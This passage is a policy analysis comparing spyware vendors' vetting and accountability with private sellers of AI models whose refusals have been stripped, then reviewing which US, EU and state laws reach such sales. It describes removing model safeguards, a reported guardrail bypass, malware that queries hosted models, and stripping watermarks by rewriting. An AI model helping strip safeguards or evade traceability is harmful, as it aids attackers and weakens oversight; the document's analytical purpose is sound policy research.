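*Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021*, from NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, gives an unusually detailed account of the company's customer checks. It says NSO had 60 customers in 40 countries, and that about half of the customers were intelligence agencies. The company scored each country using outside rankings of corruption, free expression and the rule of law. It then rated the proposed sale by the product, the agency and the length of the contract. Riskier sales needed more evidence, such as a report from an investigation firm and a local lawyer's opinion.

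NSO says it rejected about 15% of potential new Pegasus sales in the year to April 2021 because of human rights concerns it couldn't resolve. It also had a list of more than 55 countries it would never sell to. Israel's defence export agency ran its own check on each sale and refused some of NSO's licence applications. No private seller of guardrail-free models has publicly described a comparably thorough check.

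NSO released the report on 30 June 2021. Less than three weeks later, a group of news organisations began publishing the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected. NSO denied that the list showed its customers' targets. The list alone is weak evidence, but Amnesty International's technical staff examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus, or of attempts to install it, on 37.

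A senior British judge later found that the ruler of Dubai had used Pegasus to hack the phone of his ex-wife, Princess Haya. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group's alleged operation of spyware exposes more direct link*, an NSO employee testified that this was one of ten cases in which the company disconnected a customer for severe abuse.

### What NSO could see

NSO's 2021 report states that the company "has no visibility into its usage" of Pegasus. But each customer's system logs everything its operators do, including which phones they target, and the customer can't alter or delete the log. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) explains that the company may examine this log during an investigation if the customer gives permission, and may suspend a customer that won't cooperate. NSO can also shut down a customer's whole system remotely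 with a "kill switch".

NSO therefore had access to good evidence once it started an investigation, but it seldom started one unless someone outside the company prompted it. Whistleblowers, journalists and human rights groups prompted 11 of its 12 reviews in 2020. From 2021 to 2023, it received 39 reports through its outside channels and opened 19 investigations.

The company also says that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers used Pegasus over three years. This figure is a poor measure of how common abuse was, because Pegasus hides itself and most people can't complain about surveillance they haven't noticed. If only one abusive use in 20 led to an allegation, a rate of 0.5% would mean that 10% of uses were abusive. NSO credits its compliance work for a later fall in reports of misuse, but reports would also fall if Pegasus became harder to detect.

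Evidence from a lawsuit by WhatsApp suggests that NSO was even more involved in its customers' hacking. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* describes sworn statements about the hacking of 1,400 WhatsApp users in 2019. Customers entered a phone number and pressed "Install", and the system did the rest. An NSO executive testified that the company had set up the WhatsApp accounts and the servers that delivered the stolen data.

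NSO replied that only its customers operate the system and that its employees can't see the intelligence. Both could be partly true, since a company can run servers without its staff reading what passes through them. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, acknowledged that outsiders don't know what NSO knew about the targets beforehand. But NSO built and ran so much of the system that it probably could have learned more if it had wanted to.

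### What it cost NSO

In November 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist, as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported. American firms need a licence to supply a company on this list, and the department refuses licences to supply NSO by default.

WhatsApp sued NSO Group in October 2019. In December 2024 the court found that NSO had unlawfully targeted WhatsApp's users and systems, according to Amnesty International's *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case* (2025). A jury then awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages.

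In October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190. That is a fairly small penalty, since NSO had charged some customers up to $6.8 million for one year's use of its WhatsApp attacks. The ban could hurt the company much more if WhatsApp can enforce it. NSO has appealed against the ban, the damages and the finding that it was liable.

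WhatsApp's first attempt to enforce the ban failed. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court, citing 23 new accounts that it said resembled earlier NSO test accounts. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton refused on 16 October because WhatsApp hadn't provided enough detail. The ruling establishes only that WhatsApp didn't prove a violation, not that NSO obeyed the ban. WhatsApp feared that explaining how it found the accounts would teach spyware companies to avoid detection. Hamilton called this "a calculated risk". Krapiva warned that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry.

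Victims have had less success than WhatsApp in American courts. On 30 September 2026, a federal court dismissed a case that journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, brought over Pegasus attacks on them. Their lawyers plan to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

NSO ended some contracts, which is the best evidence that its promises had some effect. The Jerusalem Post's *Has NSO phone hacking co. finally gone transparent* reports that it cut off five customers between 2016 and 2021, giving up $100 million. By its own count, it suspended or cut off another six in the next two years or so and lost $57 million. In 2024 it investigated three cases of possible misuse and ended one contract, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*.

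Outsiders mostly can't check these figures because NSO doesn't name the customers, though the testimony about ten disconnections supports the general claim. The figures also reflect on the original checks. If NSO still had about 60 customers, the six it suspended or cut off were a tenth of them, and all six had presumably passed some kind of review. (Some may have signed up before NSO adopted its current procedure in 2020.)

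### Paragon's break with Italy

Paragon Solutions, another company founded in Israel, presented itself as a more responsible seller. It said it supplied its Graphite spyware only to the United States and allied democracies, which should have removed the most obvious risk, sales to undemocratic governments.

In January 2025, WhatsApp warned about 90 people that someone had targeted them with Graphite. The Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* says that 61 of them were European journalists and members of civil society, seven of them in Italy. The targets included Luca Casarini, a founder of the migrant rescue group Mediterranea, and Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage. Fanpage had sent a reporter undercover into the youth wing of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party and recorded members singing fascist songs.

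A source told The Guardian that Paragon suspended its Italian contract when the first allegations appeared and then ended it, according to LaPresse's *Paragon ends relationship with Italy* (2025). The next week, an Italian minister denied that Paragon had done so, ANSA's *Govt has already provided all Paragon declassified info* (2025) reported.

Both sides later agreed that the contract had ended but disagreed about why. Paragon said it had offered the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that it left when the authorities declined. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* describes the offer as a check of the system's logs. TechNadu's *Spyware Maker Paragon Cuts Ties with Italian Government Amid Graphite Scandal* reports that the government called the decision mutual and said that giving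 Paragon access to the logs would have exposed sensitive data. Italy's intelligence department also worried about how the country's allies would see such access.

Italy's argument has some merit, because an intelligence agency has good reasons not to show a foreign company whom it is watching. But an independent Italian investigator with access to the same logs could have protected those secrets and still looked for Cancellato's number.

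COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence agencies, found no evidence that the two agencies had targeted Cancellato, but it did find that they had used Graphite and other tools on activists. Value the Markets' *US-backed Israeli company's spyware used to target European journalists, Citizen Lab finds* reports that COPASIR considered this surveillance lawful because the government had authorised it on grounds of national security and the activists' work on irregular immigration. So a customer can pass every check, get proper authorisation, and still watch people whom the seller's marketing suggests it would protect.

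Italian prosecutors have since confirmed that both the activists and Cancellato were targeted, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Prosecutors confirm activists and journalist targeted with Paragon Solutions spyware*. The government denies any part in hacking Cancellato.

Paragon deserves more credit for this than NSO does for ending contracts with customers it didn't name. The customer was a publicly named European democracy, and Paragon gave up the contract within weeks of WhatsApp's warning. But Paragon didn't discover the problem itself, and by leaving, it lost most of its influence over what happened to the logs. It now has American owners, and *Paragon says it canceled contracts with Italy over government’s refusal to investigate* notes that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is also a customer.

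### Intellexa's companies and the Greek convictions

Intellexa, a group of companies founded by the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, sells the Predator spyware, which was developed by one of its members, Cytrox. The group has had companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell which company made a particular sale and which government should have approved it.

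The Greek case had a middleman as well. A private supplier called Krikel allegedly bought the Predator spyware used on more than 90 people in Greece in 2020 and 2021, The Record reports. The targets included government ministers, opposition politicians and prosecutors. When a private company stands between the seller and the agency, the seller's promise to sell only to governments also depends on that company.

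Citizen Lab first published evidence of Predator in Greece in late 2021. It later confirmed infections on the phones of journalist Thanasis Koukakis and Artemis Seaford, a former Meta manager, according to its *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026). Journalists then reported that Greece's intelligence service was behind the surveillance. Greece's Supreme Court cleared the service and political officials of wrongdoing in July 2024.

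On 26 February 2026, an Athens court convicted four spyware sellers: Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou, the Intellexa executive Felix Bitzios and Krikel's owner, Yiannis Lavranos. It sentenced each to 126 years and eight months but suspended the sentences until an appeal (Amnesty International, *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology*, 2026). The journalists Maltezou and Souliotis report that all four deny the charges and that the law caps the time they could serve at eight years. The court also asked prosecutors to look into more serious offences, including espionage. TechCrunch called the case the first known in which a court sentenced a spyware maker to jail over the misuse of its product.

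The United States had already blacklisted Intellexa in 2023. In 2024 it sanctioned Dilian, Hamou and several of the companies for helping to develop spyware used on Americans, including government officials. The Treasury took Hamou and two other people connected with Intellexa off its sanctions list at the end of December 2025, two months before the Greek court convicted her.

Intellexa may also have seen more of its customers' work than the other sellers admit to seeing of theirs. In December 2025, Amnesty International analysed a leaked training video that appeared to show Intellexa staff connecting remotely to customers' live surveillance systems. If they did, Intellexa could have looked for abuse itself. There appears to be no public record of Intellexa ending a contract because of abuse.

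### The four sellers compared

| Seller | What it could see of customers' use | Who found the abuse | Did it cut off customers? | Main consequences by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | Very little, by its own account | Citizen Lab, then a hacker who leaked its files | Suspended Ethiopia, then discussed a new contract | Lost its general export licence; continues as Memento Labs |
| NSO Group | Operators' logs, with the customer's permission; it also ran servers that delivered data | WhatsApp, Citizen Lab, Amnesty International, journalists | Yes, about a dozen by its own count | US blacklist, $4.4 million judgment, ban on targeting WhatsApp users |
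| Paragon | Logs, if the customer agreed | WhatsApp and Citizen Lab | Yes, Italy | Lost the Italian contract |
| Intellexa | Possibly customers' live systems | Citizen Lab and journalists | None known | US sanctions, four convictions under appeal |

These cases show that vetting let through several abusive governments, but they can't show what share of customers were abusive. Researchers looked hardest at phones belonging to journalists and activists, so they were more likely to find abuse than a lawful operation against a drug trafficker. An agency that uses spyware properly also has no reason to publish the details.

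Spyware sellers responded differently to different kinds of pressure. A public scandal made Paragon leave Italy, probably because its reputation for responsibility was part of what it sold. Hacking Team's product survived a leak, the loss of a licence and a change of owner. A private AI model seller with a valuable brand would probably behave more like Paragon, while one that could easily close and reopen under another name would have less to fear.

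### What trace would a guardrail-free model leave?

Researchers could catch spyware customers because spyware has to run on the victim's phone, where it leaves files, crash reports and records of connections to particular servers. The same traces appear on other victims' phones, so one discovery can lead to dozens more.

A guardrail-free model normally runs on the seller's or customer's computers, and the victim receives only what it wrote, such as a phishing email or a malicious program. An investigator may suspect that an AI model wrote it but usually can't tell which one. Correctly guessing the model wouldn't identify the seller either, because Abliteration.ai's version of GLM-5.3 probably writes much like the abliterated copies that anyone can download. The Hugging Face break-in left a detailed log, but the public learned which models were responsible from OpenAI, which confirmed that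 they were its own.

There are a few exceptions. Some malicious programs send requests to an AI model while they run. In 2025, Ukraine's cyber emergency team found one, LameHug, that used a Qwen model hosted through Hugging Face to write its commands. Such a program has to contain the service's address and often contains an access key, and investigators can take these to the host. Victims of a scammer's chatbot can also question the model directly, though a model's description of itself is weak evidence, as the Kriminal.ai case showed. Police who seize an attacker's computer may find the model or the prompts on it.

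A seller that hosts its model could also deliberately make the text traceable by watermarking it, which means slightly favouring certain words so that software can recognise the pattern later. Watermarking works poorly on short messages, and a customer could remove the watermark by having another model rewrite the text. The seller would also have to want others to be able to link its product to crimes.

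For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent to the evidence on a phone is therefore the seller's own log. NSO's system shows that a seller can build a log that customers can't alter, and Paragon's experience shows the problem with letting the customer refuse to open it. A model seller could avoid that problem by reserving a contractual right to inspect the log after a credible complaint, or by giving that right to an independent auditor whom the customer also trusts. But either arrangement is incompatible with strict zero retention, and many government customers would refuse it.

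An inspection right would also help less with AI models than it would have with spyware. NSO's investigations mostly began because someone had found Pegasus on a phone or heard about its misuse. Attacks written by a model seldom lead anyone to complain to the seller, so a seller who waited for complaints would rarely check the log.

Some government abuse of guardrail-free models would leave even less evidence than spyware does. An agency could use a model to sort through messages it had already intercepted and list the people most likely to organise a protest. Those people would receive no suspicious link and have nothing on their phones for Citizen Lab to find. They would probably never learn that the agency had used a model unless an insider talked or a court demanded its records.

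## Which laws and authorities reach these sales?

Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a law that stops a company from removing a model's refusals and selling the result. An American company can probably sell an ordinary foreign security firm hosted access to such a model without any government's permission. Sanctions and criminal law limit whom the company may serve and what it may knowingly help with, as they do for almost any business.

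A single case makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose a small company in California downloads GLM-5.3 from Z.AI, removes its refusals, runs the edited model on rented servers in the United States, and sells access to a security company in Germany. The German company is not on any sanctions list and tests the networks of banks that have hired it.

Abliteration.ai's business is similar to the seller's in this case. When it launched its version of GLM-5.3, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation", Gizmodo reports. He is nearly right about AI-specific rules, but he leaves out general laws.

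### The voluntary framework for new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order also states that this part of it does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

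The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models it covers as unknown. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on meetings at the White House, reports that a covered model is closed, state of the art and a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models and does not restrict them after release.

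The framework therefore probably doesn't cover the Californian seller, and it couldn't compel the seller to do anything even if it did. It is unclear whether the product counts as open, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 but nobody outside the company can download the edited copy. Fortune (2026) found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. The edited copy probably fails the "state of the art" condition anyway, since US government testers put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models at hacking.

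Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the voluntary framework to open-weight models. The extension might reach an American company that edits such a model, but only if the company volunteered. Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models like Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes more broadly that a voluntary scheme has gaps wherever major developers decline to take part.

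For the leading American developers, "voluntary" may be misleading. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's treatment of Anthropic in June was an implicit threat to every other developer. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab similarly told Fortune that the result was "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan). The government has not publicly put comparable pressure on anyone who sells modified Chinese models.

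### Export controls and the June order

Export controls are the strongest power the US government has used on an AI model so far. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main export control system for products with both civilian and military uses. The system covers goods, software and technology that leave the country, as well as technology that a company shows to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export").

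On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for something other companies may do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop American chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. Anthropic's letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

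Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

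The law firm Mayer Brown finds both uses novel. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code, and those opinions were still on the bureau's website when the firm wrote. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill suggests that some legislators think the bureau lacks that power now. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter covered the whole world.

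Members of Congress questioned the order within a week. A letter in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) called it "a significant new application" of export powers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

Commerce soon relaxed the order. On 26 June it exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, saying suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the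 order, but the withdrawal may leave a court little to decide, so the legal theory remains largely untested.

The June letter bound only Anthropic, so the Californian seller can probably still rely on the older opinions. The seller needs no licence to give the German company hosted access unless Commerce sends it a letter too. Commerce could do that quickly and privately, and the seller would then have to stop providing access or sue.

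According to Mayer Brown, the June order reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' guardrails. Commerce thus restricted a model because some users might evade its guardrails, but it has taken no public action against companies that sell models with the refusals already removed. This is partly because Mythos 5 is more capable than GLM-5.3, which foreign buyers can get regardless of what an American seller does.

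### What happens when the weights themselves leave the country

The export rules generally don't cover technology and software published for anyone to obtain, so an American may host or copy the original GLM-5.3 weights without a licence. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that created a classification for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, according to JD Supra. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and the bureau rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the classification for model weights.

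An edited copy that the seller keeps private is harder to classify, because nobody has published that version. It most likely falls into the residual category for items without a specific classification. A company can send such items to most foreign customers without a licence, but it needs one for embargoed countries, most companies on the Entity List (Commerce's list of restricted foreign organisations), and certain military uses.

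| What the seller does | Does it need an export licence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads GLM-5.3 | No | Receiving published weights is not an export |
| Gives the German company hosted access | Probably not | Commerce's published opinions treat remote use as outside the rules |
| Delivers the edited weights to the German company | Probably not | No specific classification applies to model weights |
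| Delivers the edited weights to a company on the Entity List | Probably | The edited weights are not published, so the residual category applies |
| Publishes the edited weights for everyone | Probably not | Published material is mostly outside the rules |
| Helps a Chinese military intelligence agency, by either method | Yes | A separate rule covers Americans' services as well as their exports |

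As a result, export law is in one respect stricter on private, restricted distribution than on free release. A seller probably needs a licence to deliver its edited model to one listed company, but probably doesn't need one to post the same file publicly, even though that company can then download it.

Z.AI has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, listed under its earlier name, Zhipu. That restricts what Americans may supply to Z.AI but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. Tech Policy Press reports that officials had also hinted at export controls on Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October 2026, the US government had neither banned those models nor added any company to the Entity List over distillation. It also mentions bans on government purchases of Chinese models. Depending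 on their wording, these bans could be a bigger obstacle than export law for a company selling modified GLM or DeepSeek models to American agencies.

The November rule also adds a control on remote access, which it applies through chip exports. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. "Significant" starts at 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This control doesn't affect a Californian company with American servers and a German customer. A seller with Chinese customers and servers in Malaysia would need a fairly large business to reach the threshold.

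A tougher rule on weights might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech. If they do, the government would have less power to license them.

### Sanctions

Sanctions law clearly applies to the seller. Without a licence or exemption, Americans may not do business with people or organisations on the Treasury's main sanctions list, or with companies at least half owned by listed parties. The ban covers services as well as goods, so it includes hosted access. The German company is not on the list, so the seller may serve it.

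The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control enforces these rules and can fine a company that breaks them unknowingly. In 2021, the payment company BitPay agreed to pay about $507,000 over transactions by people in places such as Iran and Crimea. BitPay had received location data on those people but hadn't screened it. A model seller that records customers' internet addresses or billing countries but doesn't screen them could face a similar case.

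A seller without identity checks has a further problem, because it doesn't know which names to compare with the sanctions list. Sanctions are therefore the closest thing in American law to a duty to vet customers, but they only require the seller to avoid particular people and places.

### Liability for a customer's crimes

A seller that helped a customer commit a crime could be guilty of aiding it. The Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that a helper is guilty only if it intended to assist the offence and knew about it in advance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the court refused to hold social media companies liable for terrorists' use of services offered to everyone. It took a similar view of gun manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

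On these facts the seller has committed no crime, because the German company has its clients' permission. If an employee there used the model to break into someone else's network, the employee could face charges. The seller probably wouldn't face charges unless it knew of the plan and kept helping.

A seller's marketing can show criminal intent when the product alone does not. Taylor Huddleston sold a remote-access program called NanoCore, which had legitimate uses, but promoted it on a forum for hackers. Huddleston pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and received a 33-month sentence. Prosecutors could use the same approach much more easily against the people behind Kriminal.ai, who advertise to criminals, than against a seller whose pages describe authorised tests.

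Zero retention makes such a case harder to prove, but American courts treat a person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as if they knew it. An ordinary privacy promise probably doesn't meet this test, but ignoring several credible complaints about the same account might.

The June executive order doesn't change much for these sales. It directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing laws against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer or to commit another crime during a break-in, but it creates no new offence for sellers.

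German law also makes it a crime to make, sell or obtain a program whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes, if this is done in preparation for such a crime. In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court held that the offence doesn't cover tools that merely could be used for that purpose, and said that people who use such tools for authorised testing aren't criminally liable under it. A general-purpose model that also writes reports and fixes bugs is therefore very unlikely to count as such a program.

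### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that train very large models to publish safety information, and the biggest of these companies to also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The law covers "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The main duties fall only on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The calculation includes later fine-tuning, but the developer must itself have used, or plan to use, that much computing power. The Californian seller is nowhere near this. Anthropic's abliteration of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of processor time. If each processor had performed 10^15 operations every second without pause, the total would have been:

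2,200 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 8 × 10^21 operations

That is less than one ten-thousandth of California's threshold, so SB 53 doesn't apply, even though removing the refusals may affect safety more than a much larger amount of ordinary training would.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't apply either. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it now uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it, and the attorney general can seek fines.

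These state laws may not last. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws and seek a federal replacement (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Pillsbury (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill from June would temporarily override some state AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and a draft bill has no effect until Congress passes it. These state laws don't cover the seller, so the outcome doesn't affect it.

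### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act can apply to American companies that offer models in the European Union, including through an API. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

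The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The important question is whether editing GLM-5.3 makes the Californian company a provider. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 say a modifier becomes the provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, they use modifications that take more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold in the Act or the guidelines:

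| Original model | Threshold for the modifier | Estimate for removing refusals |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 operations | About 0.2% of the threshold |
| Other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 operations | About 24% of the threshold |

The threshold in the second row is very low for a model as large as GLM-5.3, and the edit still doesn't reach it. A company that only removes refusals therefore probably doesn't become a provider, and the model duties stay with Z.AI, which can't do much about a copy that somebody else has edited.

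The Commission could still reach a different answer, because the one-third rule is only an indication and the underlying test is whether systemic risk has changed significantly. Cutting a model's refusal rate for clearly harmful requests from over 90% to under 12% arguably changes that risk a lot. The guidelines also don't bind courts. But the Commission chose a test based on computing power partly because companies can apply it easily, so the seller would have a strong argument for relying on it.

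The seller might have lighter duties if it offered a finished chatbot as well as an API. The Act treats such a product as an AI system, and its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, whether or not the chatbot refuses any requests.

The Act also excludes AI systems that a customer uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This doesn't help the seller in the German case, since testing a bank's network is ordinary commercial work. The exclusion would probably apply if the customer were an intelligence agency, even if the supplier were a private company. Police work is generally not national security, so the Act would still cover a police force buying the same service. The exclusion therefore removes European oversight from some of the customers these sellers most want.

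### Licences and hosting terms

Private companies could stop the seller faster than most governments. Whether they want to depends on their terms, and on whether anyone complains.

A model's licence often permits removing its guardrails. Z.AI has generally published its GLM weights under the MIT licence, and DeepSeek has done the same with its recent models. The licence lets people modify and sell the weights for almost any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice, which probably helps explain why both developers' models are popular with sellers. Meta's policy for its recent Llama models, however, bans people from intentionally removing safety measures. If Meta found out that a company had done so, it could sue the company or end its licence.

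Cloud terms matter more because the seller depends on rented machines every day. Large cloud companies generally ban customers from using their servers for illegal activity or unauthorised hacking. The German company's tests are authorised, so they would probably comply. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer on suspicion, without the evidence a prosecutor would need, and a payment company can do much the same. The seller could move to a smaller host with looser rules, but it might lose customers during the interruption.

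Hosting sites for models have similar powers but use them unevenly. Hugging Face, for example, removed one hacking model and left up others by the same creator. These sites' rules cover only the files they host, so they don't affect a seller that downloaded the original weights and never posted its edited copy.

### Rules written for hacking tools and spyware

Governments have been writing rules for exploits and spyware for more than a decade. Those rules cover particular kinds of hacking or surveillance products, and an ordinary guardrail-free model fits none of them well.

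The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use products to control. It is not binding, and each country applies it through its own export law. Since 2013 its list has included software "specially designed or modified" to create, deliver or control "intrusion software", but not the intrusion software itself. Intrusion software is roughly code that gets past a device's defences to take data or run commands.

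Abliteration changes a model's behaviour across every subject, so it would be hard to show that the seller had specially modified GLM-5.3 to create intrusion software. A company that trained a model on a large collection of exploits and sold it only for writing more of them would be much closer to the definition. The control applies to the transfer of software, but a hosted customer receives only answers. Even if an answer is a working exploit, it is not on the list, though some of the technical knowledge needed to develop it may be. China doesn't belong to the arrangement, and the controls generally exempt software in the public domain.

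The EU's dual-use regulation covers the Wassenaar list and some unlisted surveillance products. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted product if its national authority informs it that the product may contribute to repression or serious human rights violations. This rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people, which excludes a general-purpose model. The regulation applies only to exports from the EU, so it doesn't cover an American company selling from California. The German company could need a licence if it used the model to build a surveillance product and sold that product outside the EU.

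President Biden's Executive Order 14093, from March 2023, bars American agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or that foreign governments have misused in certain ways. The order appears to remain in force. It covers complete software suites that give remote access to a device without its owner's consent, so it doesn't cover a language model. It also doesn't limit what a private company may sell to a German customer.

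The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in 2024, has the broadest scope, covering commercial hacking tools and services in general. Its code of practice for governments, published in April 2025, encourages them to vet suppliers, control exports and punish irresponsible companies. A seller that advertises a model for offensive hacking might count as part of that market, but the seller of a general-purpose model probably would not. More than 20 governments have endorsed the code, which is voluntary and creates no duties for the seller.

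The table gives the position of the Californian seller in December 2026.

| Rule | Does it apply to the worked case? | Who would enforce it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release framework | Probably not | Nobody; it is voluntary | Excludes open models, and its text is secret |
| US export controls | Probably no licence needed for hosted access | Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce can change the answer for one company by private letter |
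| US sanctions | Yes, but the sale is allowed | Office of Foreign Assets Control | Misses anyone not listed or in an embargoed place |
| US law on aiding crime | Applies, but the seller has broken no law | Justice Department | Requires proof of intent, which zero retention makes harder |
| German law on hacking tools | Very unlikely | German prosecutors | Covers tools made for crime, not general ones |
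| California's SB 53 | No | State attorney general | Counts computing power and revenue, not removed safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; not yet in force | State attorney general and a new state office | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act's duties on model providers | Probably not | European Commission's AI Office | Removing refusals takes too little computing power; defence and national security uses are outside the Act |
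| Model licence | Probably permits the sale | The model's developer | The most popular base models have permissive licences |
| Cloud and hosting terms | Yes, but authorised testing probably complies | The host | Companies apply their terms unevenly, and the seller can move |
| Wassenaar controls on intrusion tools | Probably not | National export authorities | Cover specially designed software, not general models |
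| EU dual-use regulation | No | National export authorities | Covers exports from the EU only |
| 2023 US order on spyware | No | US agencies, as buyers | Covers complete spyware products |
| Pall Mall code | Creates no duties for the seller | Nobody; it is voluntary | Addressed to governments |

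## Would tighter control of private sales reduce harm?

Tighter control of the guardrail-free models on public sale today would probably reduce harm only a little. An attacker whom Abliteration.ai turned away could download an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 or subscribe to a competing service. Control would matter much more if a seller had a model clearly better at hacking than anything free, but no such product is publicly known.

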